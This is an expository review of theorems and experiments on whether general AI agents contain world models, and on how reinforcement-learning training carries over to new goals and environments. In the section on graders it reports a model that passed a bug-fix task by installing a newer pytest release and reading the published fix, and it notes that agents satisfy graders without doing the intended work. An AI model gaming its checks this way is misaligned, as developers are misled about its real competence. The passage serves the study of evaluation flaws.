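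With three blocks and a budget of four simulations, the full model never found a rewarding state, and its plans did not finish the task within ten steps. The partial model needed 2.75 simulations on average and finished in five steps. When a program supplied the correct affordances, the task took two steps. The partial model made about 43 calls to the language model, slightly more than the full model's 40, but correct affordances reduced the number to about 16. With five blocks, the partial model earned an average reward of 1.56 in the simulated environment, compared with 0.79 for the full model. With seven blocks, the rewards were 0.21 and −0.84. These are averages of only four runs, and some of the differences in search quality were within the noise.

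The experiment shows that a language model's predictions about blocks are good enough to help a planner, provided that something narrows the choice of actions. It does not test the theorem about partial models, because the researchers prompted the language model for predictions directly instead of recovering them from an agent's choices. The theorem and the experiment are therefore separate reasons to expect partial world models.

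### From varied tasks to a general model

Richens and colleagues use their own result to explain why large models can do things that nobody trained them to do. To perform well on a variety of training tasks, an agent has to learn how its environment responds to actions. That knowledge is enough in principle to find a good policy for any other clearly defined goal in the same environment. If training on ordinary deployments taught a model that each one succeeds 70% of the time, it could use this to plan a product launch that it had never practised. (Whether trained skills do carry over in this way is the subject of a later section.)

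The first step of the argument is the weak one, because the theorem assumes competence, which training may not produce. A model could pass all of DeepSeek's 85,000 tasks by memorising 85,000 sequences of actions. Its choices would then show that those sequences work, but very little about what any other action does. Memorising the answers to the diagnostic goals would reveal more, because those answers contain the transition probabilities. The argument therefore depends on which goals the training covers, and ordinary repairs were not chosen to reveal probabilities.

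It is also hard to train a model on goals it can't yet achieve at all. DeepSeek kept a general task only if its model had solved it at least once in 100 attempts, so the starting model's abilities limited what it could practise. This limit moves during training, because the model begins to occasionally solve tasks it used to always fail. That is why Barber and Denain's interviewees want a smooth range of difficulty.

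Training on the model's own actions does have an advantage over training on text. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic World Modeling* that an agent's experience supplies data about the situations in which its decisions matter most. A software agent that has broken the invoice page many times has seen that failure far more often than a model trained only on web text.

Richens and colleagues conclude from the theorem that training an agent to handle a wide range of real-world goals is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world. If nobody can learn how the shop's customers will respond to a change, no system of rewards will produce an agent that reliably achieves long goals that depend on that response.

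Researchers can measure a model's competence after training, so a supporter of the third view doesn't need a proof that training produces it. They could put the model in a small environment, give it diagnostic goals and count how many it achieves. Scores for bug fixes and office work can't replace this test, but they make it reasonable to expect today's models to do better on it than a base model.

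### What a grader can check

A task can enter a training suite only if something can score it. *UI-Mate* (2026), on agents that operate ordinary software, requires at minimum that the grader give 0 to the starting state and 1 to a finished example. DeepSeek describes its general tasks as hard to solve but easy to verify. A founder of a company that builds environments told Barber and Denain that laboratories favour work that is both valuable and quantifiable.

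The kind of task affects how much a model needs to learn about the consequences of its actions. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) distinguishes tasks that score a final answer from tasks in which the agent must change its surroundings and deal with the result. By this distinction, the search questions that make up 59% of DeepSeek's agent tasks are of the first kind, because looking something up doesn't change the web. Even planning the trip from Hangzhou only requires the agent to query a database. Another 29% of the tasks are software repairs, in which an early edit can cause a later failure.

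The shop owner can turn "charge nothing for delivery on orders of exactly 50 euros" into a test that runs in seconds. "Make customers happier with our delivery" would take weeks to score, and the result would depend on people, the weather and the courier. A training suite will therefore contain many goals like the first and few like the second. Nayebi's point about untested distinctions implies that success on such a suite doesn't guarantee that the model knows anything about customers.

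Simulated workplaces extend the range of goals a model can be trained on, but the model learns how the simulation behaves. One laboratory researcher told Barber and Denain that many copies of websites are too buggy to be useful. If the builder of a copy of the shop's payment system never programmed a delay for refunds, a model trained on it might learn that refunds are instant, which is true only in the copy.

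Agents also find ways to satisfy a grader without doing the intended work. Xiaomi gave its model an old version of pytest, a testing tool, and asked it to fix a bug. The model installed a newer release and read the published fix there. This is success by the theorem's standard, since the goal was to make the tests pass. But it shows that the model knows where to find fixes and reveals little about how the code responds to edits. Xiaomi now blocks the network, removes later versions from each project's history, and has a separate agent search for loopholes until it finds none. It also checks attempts during training in case the model discovers new loopholes.

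Developers can score less clear-cut work by giving another model a list of criteria. Xiaomi does this for business documents, and judges the look of a website by comparing several designs. These methods cover more kinds of work, but the judge sees only the finished product. The judge has the same weakness as the expert in Silver and Sutton's example, who picks the better cake recipe before anyone has baked the cake.

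Imitation avoids the problem of scoring. In *WorkFactory*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 112,686 tasks from 612 occupations. One task requires the agent to work out shipment sizes before choosing a supplier, because the sizes determine which discounts apply. The researchers had a stronger model carry out the tasks, typically in about 57 turns, and trained smaller models to imitate its recorded attempts. On a test of professional work, one smaller model's Elo rating, which is based on head-to-head comparisons, rose from 879 to 1565.

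This kind of imitation is safer than learning from the engineers' log because the record includes the files and tool results the teacher saw, so the teacher's choices don't depend on a dashboard the student can't see. But the student is still learning from someone else's actions, and what it learns depends heavily on the teacher. When Zeng and colleagues used a stronger teacher on the same tasks, the student's rating was 235 points higher.

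## The view that competence stays patchy, and how much is enough

Models trained this way are strong at some things and weak at others. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, rates models by how long a skilled person needs for the tasks they can do. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models now succeed half the time on tasks with checkable answers that take people up to 27 hours. When METR set work that calls for judgment, the models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment and colleagues also report progress on hard-to-score tasks. But in *Have AI capabilities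 accelerated?*, Epoch AI found the recent speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, and warned that it may not extend to other work.

According to the view that competence stays patchy, this unevenness is normal for any agent much smaller than its world. A language model would then have an accurate model of some parts of its world and a poor one of others. We can't use the theorem about goals to work out which parts it models accurately, because the theorem requires one failure rate δ over every goal, and a single goal on which the system always fails makes δ equal to 1. Four papers published in 2026 weaken the theorem's requirements in different ways.

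### How small shortfalls compound

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) begin *World Models in Pieces* by proving that one class of agents can't meet the requirement. These agents fall short of the best possible agent on at least one goal, by a fraction γ. Repeating that goal N times, with a return to the starting point between repetitions, makes a longer goal. The agent's chance of completing the longer goal, relative to the best agent's, is at most (1 − γ)^N. This falls towards zero as N grows, so for any failure rate below 1, there is some goal on which the agent exceeds it.

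If an agent deploys the web shop's new version 90% as reliably as the best agent would, its chance of failing at least once is 52% over seven deployments and more than 90% over 22. If it is 99.9% as reliable, that chance passes 50% after 693 deployments.

The proof covers only agents that choose without randomness and consider only the goal and the current state. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, and it reads what has happened so far, so it might learn from its third deployment how to do the fourth better. The proof also assumes that the agent handles each repetition exactly as it would handle the goal on its own. The result comes from errors multiplying over goals of unlimited length. Lu and colleagues motivate it with the big world hypothesis, but the size of the world plays no part in the proof, which would work equally well in an environment with two states.

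It therefore doesn't contradict Richens and colleagues, who fix the goal depth in advance. But compounding does limit how precise their theorem can be. Suppose each extra sub-goal reduces an agent's chance of success, relative to the best agent's, by 1%. Increasing the depth n then tightens the error bound, but it also raises δ, which loosens it. The bound is tightest at a depth of about 100, where the theorem fixes a 50% chance to within 0.12. With a 10% reduction per sub-goal, the bound never gets below 0.40, which is close to useless. With a 0.1% reduction, it gets down to 0.04. So an agent whose errors compound has to be very reliable at each step before long goals reveal anything precise about what it knows.

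### Certifying one transition at a time

Lu and colleagues then ask what good performance on only some goals can show. They call a goal specific to a transition if the best possible agent's chance of success depends only on that transition's probability. Bets on deployments are specific in this sense, as long as the agent can always return to the starting point. Even if the agent is incompetent at everything else, its choices in these bets reveal its estimate of the chance that a deployment succeeds.

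Their bets differ slightly from the earlier ones. The agent either presses green and then needs exactly r successes in n attempts, or presses red and needs exactly r + 1. With ten deployments and a true success rate of 70%, the chance of exactly six successes is 20%, of exactly seven 27%, and of exactly eight 23%. The best agent therefore presses red when choosing between six and seven successes, and green when choosing between seven and eight. It switches to green at r = 7, so the estimated success rate is (r + 0.5)/(n + 1) = 7.5/11, or about 0.68.

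For an agent with a failure rate of at most δ on these goals, where δ is below one half, the error satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ [1/(2(n + 1)) + δP(1 − P)] / (1 − 2δ).

With P = 0.5, 100 attempts and δ = 0.01, the new bound on the error is 0.008, while the theorem of Richens and colleagues gives 0.05 for goals of the same length. For an agent that fails more often, the new bound is weaker. At δ = 0.2 it is 0.09, compared with 0.06, and more attempts hardly help, because the part that contains δ doesn't shrink as n grows. It doesn't shrink because the bets can be between outcomes that are almost equally likely, such as exactly 700 and exactly 701 successes in a thousand deployments. An agent that picks the wrong one loses almost nothing, so even a small tolerance for failure allows many wrong picks.

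A software agent with a world model "in pieces" might correctly predict what happens when it runs the shop's tests, reverts an edit or restarts the server, but not how customers react to a higher delivery charge. Good performance on the right bets would certify the agent's model of each of those technical transitions. Lu and colleagues make no claim about transitions that fail this test, since either a wrong model or bad planning could cause the failure.

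A plan is then only as reliable as the agent's grasp of each step in it. An agent that has mastered every step of a long database migration can carry it out, even if it doesn't understand customers. But if a plan includes a price rise halfway through, understanding the other steps won't make up for not understanding customers. Lu and colleagues give the example of web tasks that depend on one step, such as logging in, choosing the right version of a product or submitting the checkout form. They suggest training agents hardest on such steps.

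They tested the procedure on agents that planned with a model built from limited experience. In a random environment with 20 states, the average error on certified transitions fell as the goals got longer, while the error on the others stayed high. In a maze of 625 cells, they placed a key and a door where the procedure had certified the agent's model, and the agent fetched the key and unlocked the door by a nearly optimal route. When they placed a pen and paper where certification had failed, the agent often went round in circles. Like the agents that Richens and colleagues tested, these agents had a built-in model, so the test shows only that the procedure can find the accurate parts of a model.

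The procedure also has to compare the agent's choices with the true transition probability, so the examiner must already know that number, for instance from a simulator or a log. This is easy for test runs and hard for customers. The areas where someone could certify a language model are therefore much the same as those where laboratories can build graders. Behaviour alone won't fill the gap. Lu and colleagues prove that when an agent does badly on a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour would count as good. (The difference that they guarantee between the false model and the true one can be tiny. For goals of depth 50 it might be 0.003.)

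### When failure is low on average

Nayebi keeps the full range of diagnostic goals but averages the failure rate over them, and allows the agent to choose at random. The proof rests on a simple fact about bets. Suppose the better side wins with probability ½ + m and the worse side with probability ½ − m, and the agent backs the worse side with probability w. Then its failure rate is

δ = w × 4m/(1 + 2m).

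In the bet on whether at most six of ten deployments will succeed, the two sides have chances of 35% and 65%, so the margin m is 0.15. An agent that always backs the worse side has a failure rate of 0.46, and one that does so a tenth of the time has a failure rate of 0.046. The larger the margin, the fewer wrong bets a low failure rate allows, and when m is near zero, an agent can back the worse side every time and still have a failure rate near zero.

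An agent that flips a coin for its first press has w = ½, so its failure rate is 2m/(1 + 2m). This rate is highest when one side is certain to win, where it equals one half. Over the eleven bets with k from 0 to 10, the agent's failure rate averages 0.43. The agent doesn't need to know how often deployments succeed, so an average failure rate of one half doesn't prove anything about what an agent knows. Richens and colleagues could draw conclusions from a δ of 0.5 only because they assumed the agent never chooses at random.

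Write δ̄ for the average failure rate over all transitions and all values of k, and let n be the number of attempts in each bet, which makes the goal depth 2n + 1. Nayebi proves that the average error in the recovered probabilities is at most

t/√n + δ̄/c + a term of order 1/n,

where c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ) and t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)). Here γ is a number between 0 and ½ that the analyst picks to separate clear bets from near toss-ups. With γ = ¼, a bet is clear if the better side wins at least 75% of the time, c is 2/3 and t is 1.73. For 100 attempts and an average failure rate of 0.05, the bound is 0.173 + 0.075, or about 0.25. The constants in the proof add another 0.04 for the last term. Other choices of γ barely help.

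The 0.075 comes from wrong answers to clear bets, which can make up at most 7.5% of all the agent's bets. The 0.173 comes from the near toss-ups, which the proof assumes the agent always gets wrong. Nayebi bounds their number with a deliberately cautious inequality, which allows for about 17 of the 101 values of k. For a transition probability of 50%, only 6 are that close, so the actual error would be smaller than the bound.

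Even so, a world model with an average error of 0.25 is poor, and in an environment with many states the standard is easier to meet than it looks. Suppose there are 20 states and each action leads to one of five with equal probability, so the other 15 never follow that action. An agent that always presses green, betting every time on "at most k", wins all the bets about those 15. With 100 attempts per bet, its average failure rate is about 0.044, which meets the standard of 0.05, yet it has learned only that most transitions don't happen. An observer would recover a probability of zero for every transition, with an average error of 0.05, well within what the theorem allows. With more states, this agent's average would look even better.

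A fairer test would average over only the transitions that can occur, and on those the same agent's failure rate is 0.17. Later in the paper, when dealing with agents that see only part of the state, Nayebi guards against constant policies by requiring each side of the bet to be clearly right in some minimum share of tests.

The averaging removes a serious obstacle, since any real language model will fail some goals completely. Khetarpal and colleagues also allowed for failures, but they assumed that failures on different goals are independent. Nayebi doesn't need that assumption, because a model that is wrong about deployments for many values of k at once just has a higher average.

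### Random choices and two-way goals

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, also allows random choices but keeps the limit on the worst failure. The theorem requires δ to be below one half, because an agent at exactly one half could toss a coin on every bet and reveal nothing. Below that level, the agent has to favour the better side whenever a bet is lopsided enough. The observer therefore looks for the last k at which the agent is at least as likely to press red as green. With L = ln(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)), the error is at most

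√(2P(1 − P)L/n) + 2L/(3n) + 1/n,

where n is again the number of attempts. L grows without limit as δ approaches one half.

The table gives the guaranteed error for a transition probability of 50% and 100 attempts per bet. The figures for Nayebi use γ = ¼, leave out the last term, and bound an average over transitions.

| Theorem | Which failures count | Random choice allowed? | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
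|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues | The worst on any goal | No | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Lu and colleagues | The worst on goals about one transition | No | 0.02 | 0.09 | No bound |
| Cifuentes | The worst on any goal | Yes | 0.08 | 0.09 | No bound |
| Nayebi | The average over diagnostic goals | Yes | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.92 |

Allowing random choices weakens the result only slightly, as long as there is a limit on each failure. Limiting only the average failure weakens it much more, because the proof then has to allow for lapses that occur where they most damage the estimate.

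Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. A bet on whether at most seven of ten deployments will succeed covers 1,024 orders of success and failure, each a separate sequence in the composite goal. A two-way goal has only two sequences, in which the agent either presses green and then needs r successful deployments in a row, or presses red and then needs s failures in a row.

If P is 0.7, three successes in a row have a 34% chance and a single failure has a 30% chance, so the best agent chooses the three successes. Four successes in a row have a 24% chance, so it chooses the single failure over those. An observer who sees only these two choices can infer that P is between 0.68 and 0.72. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 would have to make the same choices, but the observer could then only narrow P to between 0.67 and 0.74.

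For an agent that doesn't choose at random, Cifuentes proves that with two-way goals the error shrinks roughly as (log n)/n, faster than 1/√n. The proof again assumes a δ below one half, though Cifuentes suspects the method would work without this. Two-way goals are also closer to what people ask of language models. An engineer might well want three clean deployments in a row, for example. But finer estimates need longer runs, and a run of thirty successes at 70% each happens about twice in 100,000 tries. An examiner could not realistically measure an agent's success rate on such a goal directly, and would have to rely on the agent's first press.

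### What the agent cannot see

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent sees the whole state, which a software agent rarely does. Cifuentes proves that the bound for random policies still holds when the agent sees only part of the state, or none of it.

This is less remarkable than it sounds, because the agent has unlimited time in these bets. After its first press, it can do as well by acting at random as by finding its way carefully, so it only needs to know which side of the bet is more likely to win. The goals also refer to the true state, so the agent can achieve one without noticing. Cifuentes points out that an agent might need no knowledge of the environment if the goals referred only to what it observes, and that the result might fail if time mattered. For language models, unlimited time is unrealistic, but goals about the true state are realistic, since a grader that runs hidden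 tests does check the true state.

Nayebi asks instead what an agent must be able to predict when it sees only part of its environment. The agent bets on whether a given observation will follow a fixed series of actions, then takes those actions whichever way it bet. Even if the agent always makes the better bet, its choices don't show what the exact probabilities are. For example, an agent betting on whether a crashed server or a corrupt cache caused an outage will choose the server whether the probability of a crash is 60% or 90%.

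To recover the probability of an outcome, the examiner has the agent choose between betting on that outcome and taking a lottery ticket, and varies the ticket's chance of winning. An agent that prefers the bet to a 70% ticket but not to an 80% ticket puts the probability between 70% and 80%. With K evenly spaced tickets and an average failure rate of δ̄, the mean squared error in the recovered probabilities is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²). For ten tickets and an average failure rate of 0.01, this bound is 0.0225, or a root-mean-square error of at most 0.15. With one ticket, the recovered probability could be off by 0.5 even if the agent never failed.

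With the tickets, an examiner can learn a probability from a bet on a single action instead of a long series of attempts. Nayebi recommends the method for advanced agents in open-ended settings, and it would be far easier to use on a language model than bets on a hundred deployments. But the conclusion is now close to the premise, because the examiner in effect rewards the agent for accurate forecasts and then finds forecasts in its choices. The theorem can't establish whether a model that is good at repairing software would also be good at these bets.

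An agent that can't see everything also needs memory. Suppose two outages end in the same error page, but an earlier line in the log distinguishes the one where a restart will work at least 75% of the time from the one where it will work at most 25% of the time. An agent that keeps no record of that line must make the same bet in both cases about whether a restart will work, and by Nayebi's theorem its failure rate on the two bets averages at least one third. A language model can normally reread the log, so the theorem matters more when the harness cuts or summarises earlier text to save space.

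*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about agents that know their goal but not which version of the environment they are in. Richens and Everitt's theorem about shifts assumes that the agent knows which intervention is in force. Language models often lack this information. The same deployment command might update a test copy in one project and the live shop in another, and the request may not specify which.

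If two versions of a task call for different actions in the same state, and the wrong action lowers performance enough, then an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must have different memories when it reaches that state in each version. Yamin and colleagues tested this in a small maze with a fork. The agent was given a goal, either the upper or the lower end, but in one version of the maze the up and down controls were swapped. Always committing to one arm would succeed 50% of the time. A network without memory succeeded only 19% of the time, because the contradictory feedback kept it from committing to either arm. A network given its last few positions and actions reached 88%, and one given the version reached 100%.

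A simple classifier could tell which version the agent was in from the internal activity of the networks with memory at least 97% of the time, but only after the agent had tried an arm and come back. On the first arrival, the classifier did no better than chance, because nothing had yet revealed the swap. The theorem therefore matters only where an agent can recover from its mistakes and learn from them. If one wrong command destroys the live shop, no agent can do well in both versions unless someone tells it which one it is in.

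Yamin and colleagues also prove that the local transition probabilities can be read from an agent's memory if that memory is good enough to predict the values of certain one-step test goals. This condition nearly assumes the result, since the value of such a goal is a prediction about the next state. The experiment is more informative. A decoder used the memory of one network that had seen only its positions to predict the next position at the fork. It was wrong 17% of the time, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common one.

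### Why a 27-hour task is not a deep goal

METR's results might seem to measure the quantities in these theorems, with 27 hours as the depth n and a 50% success rate as a δ of 0.5. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced METR's measure, the 50% time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed people with relevant expertise on a range of tasks, and defined a model's horizon as the time people typically take for tasks that the model completes half the time. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's interview with a METR researcher, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026).

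Working time measures human effort, not depth. A repair that takes a person 27 hours may have a depth of only 1, like any ordinary bug fix. A bet on 100 deployments has a depth of 201, but an engineer could quickly write a short script for it.

Nor do the hours measure difficulty evenly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. A rise in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier to achieve than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. The human times are uncertain too, because METR averages only the successful attempts and estimates the time for tasks that nobody completed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that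 a systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That would put 27 hours anywhere from 12 to 62. (The rate at which horizons double is much less sensitive to such errors.)

The success rate can't be converted directly into δ either. A 50% success rate means a δ of 0.5 only if the best possible agent would always succeed. If missing information limits every agent to 60% on some task, an agent that succeeds half the time has a δ of 0.17. The 50% is also an average over tasks. A model might always solve half of the 27-hour tasks and never solve the rest, so its failure rate on the worst tasks would be 1. And a benchmark usually sets only one goal in each environment, so even a perfect score would leave most of the transition probabilities untested.

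The two kinds of 50% also differ in how much knowledge they require. Flipping a coin achieves at least half of the best possible success rate on an either-or bet, but random commands would practically never pass the tests on a 27-hour repair. A model that succeeds at such a repair half the time must therefore know a great deal, though the theorems don't show how to work out from that success what it knows about any particular transition. An evaluator could find out by pausing the model at several points in a repair and offering it a choice between a bet on the next test result and a lottery ticket. To get the true frequencies, the evaluator could run the same command many times from a saved copy of the sandbox.

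## Whether trained breadth carries over to new goals and conditions

Suppose a model has practised repairing the web shop's code. A request to abolish free delivery would be a new goal in the same environment. Switching to a payment company that takes three days to issue refunds would change the environment. If a customer, rather than the owner, reported the old delivery bug, only the wording would be new. Researchers call success in any of these cases "generalization", but each theorem requires a particular kind. The theorem about goals requires success at a huge range of goals under fixed rules, and the theorem about shifts requires good decisions when the rules change and the agent knows how they have changed. Neither requires an agent to cope with an entirely different environment, such as a hospital's booking system, although most people would expect that of a general agent.

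*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) points out that researchers have used the term "environment scaling" for three ways developers can vary training: collecting more attempts at the same tasks, setting more tasks under the same rules, and building new worlds with different rules.

The four views lead to different predictions. If predicting text is enough, a base model already has most of the abilities it needs, and later training should mainly make those abilities dependable. If learning from text is the wrong kind of training, models should struggle wherever they have to find out for themselves what their actions do. If the third view is right, wider training should help models succeed on tasks less like the ones they trained on. If the fourth is right, they should succeed only on tasks fairly close to their training.

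### Practice in one environment

Reinforcement learning in one environment helps a great deal with new tasks there and much less with tasks in other environments. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained two language models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, in one of five text environments at a time: an online shop, a search engine, a simulated household, a grid world and a crafting game based on Minecraft. In the shop, they trained the larger model only on the easier tasks, and its score on the harder ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. Like the theorem about goals, this experiment varied the goal and kept the rules fixed, but every task was an ordinary shopping request.

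The gains carried over much less to other environments. On average, the larger model gained 41 points in the environment where it had trained and 3.4 points in the others. The smaller model gained 51 and 3.3 points.

These averages combine large gains and large losses. Practice with the search engine raised the larger model's shopping score from 28.6 to 47.1. The untrained model had tended to paste the whole request into the shop's search bar, while the trained one searched for the key details. But practice in the grid world lowered the shopping score to about 10. The grid world lists the permitted actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on this list, which the shop doesn't provide. In both cases the model carried over a way of working rather than knowledge of what its actions would lead to.

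In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters in one environment and tested it in others, where its performance mostly fell. Training in the shop cut its success at household tasks from 25.8% to 10.8%, and training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box to a target, cut its success at shopping from 34.4% to 15.0%. Xi and colleagues also tested shop-trained models on household tasks, but their larger model's score fell by only 2 points and their smaller model's rose by 10. The choice of model and the details of training seem to matter as much as the choice of environments.

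Realism didn't predict which environments were good for training. Training on Sokoban preserved more of the model's abilities than training on household tasks, although household tasks look more like real work. Liu and colleagues suspect that the amount of information in each state and the length of the plans matter. Four environments are too few to establish this, but the researchers tested the effect of information directly by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to the training environments. After training on Sokoban, the model's shopping score was 24.8% with these details and 15.0% without them, both well below the 34.4% it scored before training.

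*Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) reports the same boundary in puzzles. An agent trained on small Sokoban puzzles with one box did better on larger puzzles with two boxes than an agent trained on those directly, but transferring its skill to FrozenLake, a different grid game, was difficult. All these results fit the view that competence stays patchy, but they are weak evidence against the third view because nobody claims that training in a single environment produces a general agent.

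### More kinds of task

The best controlled test of variety is in *RLVE*, by Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025). They wrote 400 programs, each of which generates unlimited problems of one type and checks the answers. The problems include sorting a list, finding an integral and solving a Sudoku. They set aside 50 types for testing and trained four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the remaining types, with the same set-up each time. For all four models, training on more types led to higher accuracy on the 50 test types. Since a single program can produce unlimited problems, the improvement came from variety and not from the amount of data.

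Variety also helped a model that had nearly stopped improving. ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model, had already received more than 20,000 processor-hours of reinforcement learning on about 136,000 problems. A further 3,600 hours on the same problems raised its average score on six tests of mathematics, coding and logic by only 0.5 points. When Zeng and colleagues trained it on their 400 types instead, it gained 3.4 points in 1,100 hours.

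This is good evidence for the third view, but it concerns only new goals. The model answers each problem in one reply, and no environment responds to its actions. The held-out types also come from the same collection as the training types, so a training set of 256 types is more likely than a set of 4 to include one that closely resembles a test problem. The gains on the six outside tests are harder to explain this way, but they are small.

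*EnvFactory* (2026) trained three models in 50, 75 or 85 simulated environments where an agent uses tools over many steps, then tested them on unfamiliar tools. Scores rose with each increase in the number of environments. The gain from 75 to 85 was smaller than the gain from 50 to 75, which *EnvFactory* interprets as diminishing returns. But the second increase added only 10 environments and the first added 25, so a smaller gain would be expected even without diminishing returns. The number of training tasks probably rose too, in which case the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more varied environments from the effect of more tasks.

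In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), a model trained on 20,000 artificial problems of four kinds did better on mathematics tests than one trained on 25,000 real problems from coding contests. The number of problems can't explain this result. Greater variety might, but the first model's problems also differed in being artificial.

Training in an additional environment can also lower a model's scores elsewhere. Xi and colleagues trained their larger model in two environments in turn and tested it in the other three. Its shopping score was 38.3 after the crafting game alone, but 23.0 after the crafting game and then the grid world. Order also mattered. The model scored 16 points higher on the crafting game when it trained in the grid world and then the search engine than when it trained in the same two in reverse. So the effect of a second environment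 depends on the habits the model learns there. With hundreds of environments, a habit that works in only one of them presumably earns little reward overall, which may be why the larger experiments show steadier gains.

None of these studies measures how a model does on its worst goals. The condition in Nayebi's theorem averages over goals, so a rise in average accuracy on unfamiliar problems brings a model closer to meeting it. But the model's success rate could remain zero on some goals, and Theorem 1 would then still guarantee nothing.

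### What reinforcement learning adds to a base model

Transfer would be limited if reinforcement learning taught few new abilities and mainly made existing ones more dependable. The usual way to investigate this is a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a test has two problems. A base model solves problem A on 50% of attempts and problem B on 2%. After training, the model solves A on 90% of attempts and never solves B. The averages over the two problems are then:

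| Model | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 26% | 59% | 93% |
| Trained | 45% | 50% | 50% |

The trained model does better with one attempt at a problem, but the base model does better with ten or a hundred, because it occasionally solves a problem that the trained model no longer solves.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found this pattern on several mathematics tests. The trained models did better when allowed few attempts, but the base models consistently overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On this evidence, training made some solutions more likely and others less likely, and added none that the base model couldn't already find. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) likewise concludes that the current method mostly preserves a base model's range of solutions. It adds that such training seems unlikely to produce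 advanced reasoning in a model like GPT-2.

Critics answered that pass@k counts lucky guesses. If the answer to a problem is a whole number from 1 to 100, a model that guesses at random 200 times has an 87% chance of being right at least once. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By this stricter measure, training helped at every value of k. This result weakens the original finding considerably for problems with short answers, but less for software, where a random program would hardly ever pass the tests.

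Supporters of much longer training also replied, in ProRL and elsewhere, that base models keep their advantage only in subjects where pretraining had already made them good, and that reinforcement learning can add a great deal in others. ProRL's own model had stopped improving until Zeng and colleagues gave it new types of problem, which shows that longer training alone has limits.

What the model practises at each stage also matters. Standard training can't use problems that the model never solves, but *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) treats this as a flaw in the method that a better order of problems can correct. It counts an ability as new if the model can solve a problem that it previously couldn't solve in the same large number of attempts. The programs in *RLVE* similarly make a type of problem harder whenever the model gets 90% of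 the current level right.

Part of the disagreement is about what to call a large gain in reliability. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps and a base model gets each step right 80% of the time. It will complete the proof about twice in ten billion attempts. If training raises its reliability at each step to 99%, it will succeed in 37% of attempts. Training has only "sharpened" the model, since it could already do every step, but it now often completes a proof that it almost never could before. The distinction between a new ability and a more reliable old one therefore matters much less for long tasks.

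The theorems depend only on how often the system succeeds, regardless of where its abilities come from. In the two-problem example, suppose the best possible agent would always solve both. Training reduces the average failure rate from 0.74 to 0.55 but raises the worst from 0.98 to 1, so it brings the model closer to the condition in Nayebi's theorem and further from the one in Theorem 1. A hundred attempts would recover some of the lost range, but only where the agent can check each attempt and start again, which it can't do with a live web shop.

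The pass@k results are good evidence for the first view's claim that much of the ability comes from pretraining. They don't refute the third view, because an ability that appears once in a thousand attempts is of little use to an agent until training makes it reliable.

### Changed rules that the model is told about

The theorem about shifts assumes that the agent knows what has changed. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) tested a simple version of this with a card game and a navigation task, where written instructions stated the rules. (SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning on example answers.) In the card game, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The navigation task switched from absolute directions, such as "north", to relative ones, such as "left".

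Lambert reports that in the text-only version of the navigation task, the model chose the right step under the new rule 80.8% of the time before training. After training under the old rule, this rose to 91.8% with reinforcement learning but fell to 1.3% with supervised training.

If every training example states that a king counts as 10, a model that imitates the examples may learn to ignore the statement, because reading it doesn't help. But the reinforcement-learning runs also used only one rule, so they gave the model no more reason to read it. The difference in results may come from how much each method changes the model. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) cites evidence that reinforcement learning leaves a model closer to where it started, since the model learns from its own attempts. The model would then keep its earlier ability to follow instructions. This would explain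 why reinforcement learning did no damage, but not why accuracy rose by 11 points. That rise is evidence that part of what the model learned under one rule was useful under the other.

Reinforcement learning does not always generalize better than supervised training. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* finds that ordinary supervised training can match or beat it if the data are suitable. For instance, if a king counted as 10 in half the training examples and as 13 in the other half, a model would have to read the rule to know which value to use.

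A theoretical study, *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026), supports both sides. In its simplified mathematical model, both kinds of training lead to high accuracy on familiar problems. Reinforcement learning also carries over to any mixture of new prompts, but supervised training does so only for methods that the examples cover well. A method is well covered if its probability in the training answers is at least 1/log K, where K sets the size of the mathematical model (about 14% for K = 1,000). Supervised training on a narrow set of examples should therefore fail as the navigation model did, while supervised training on a broad set should not.

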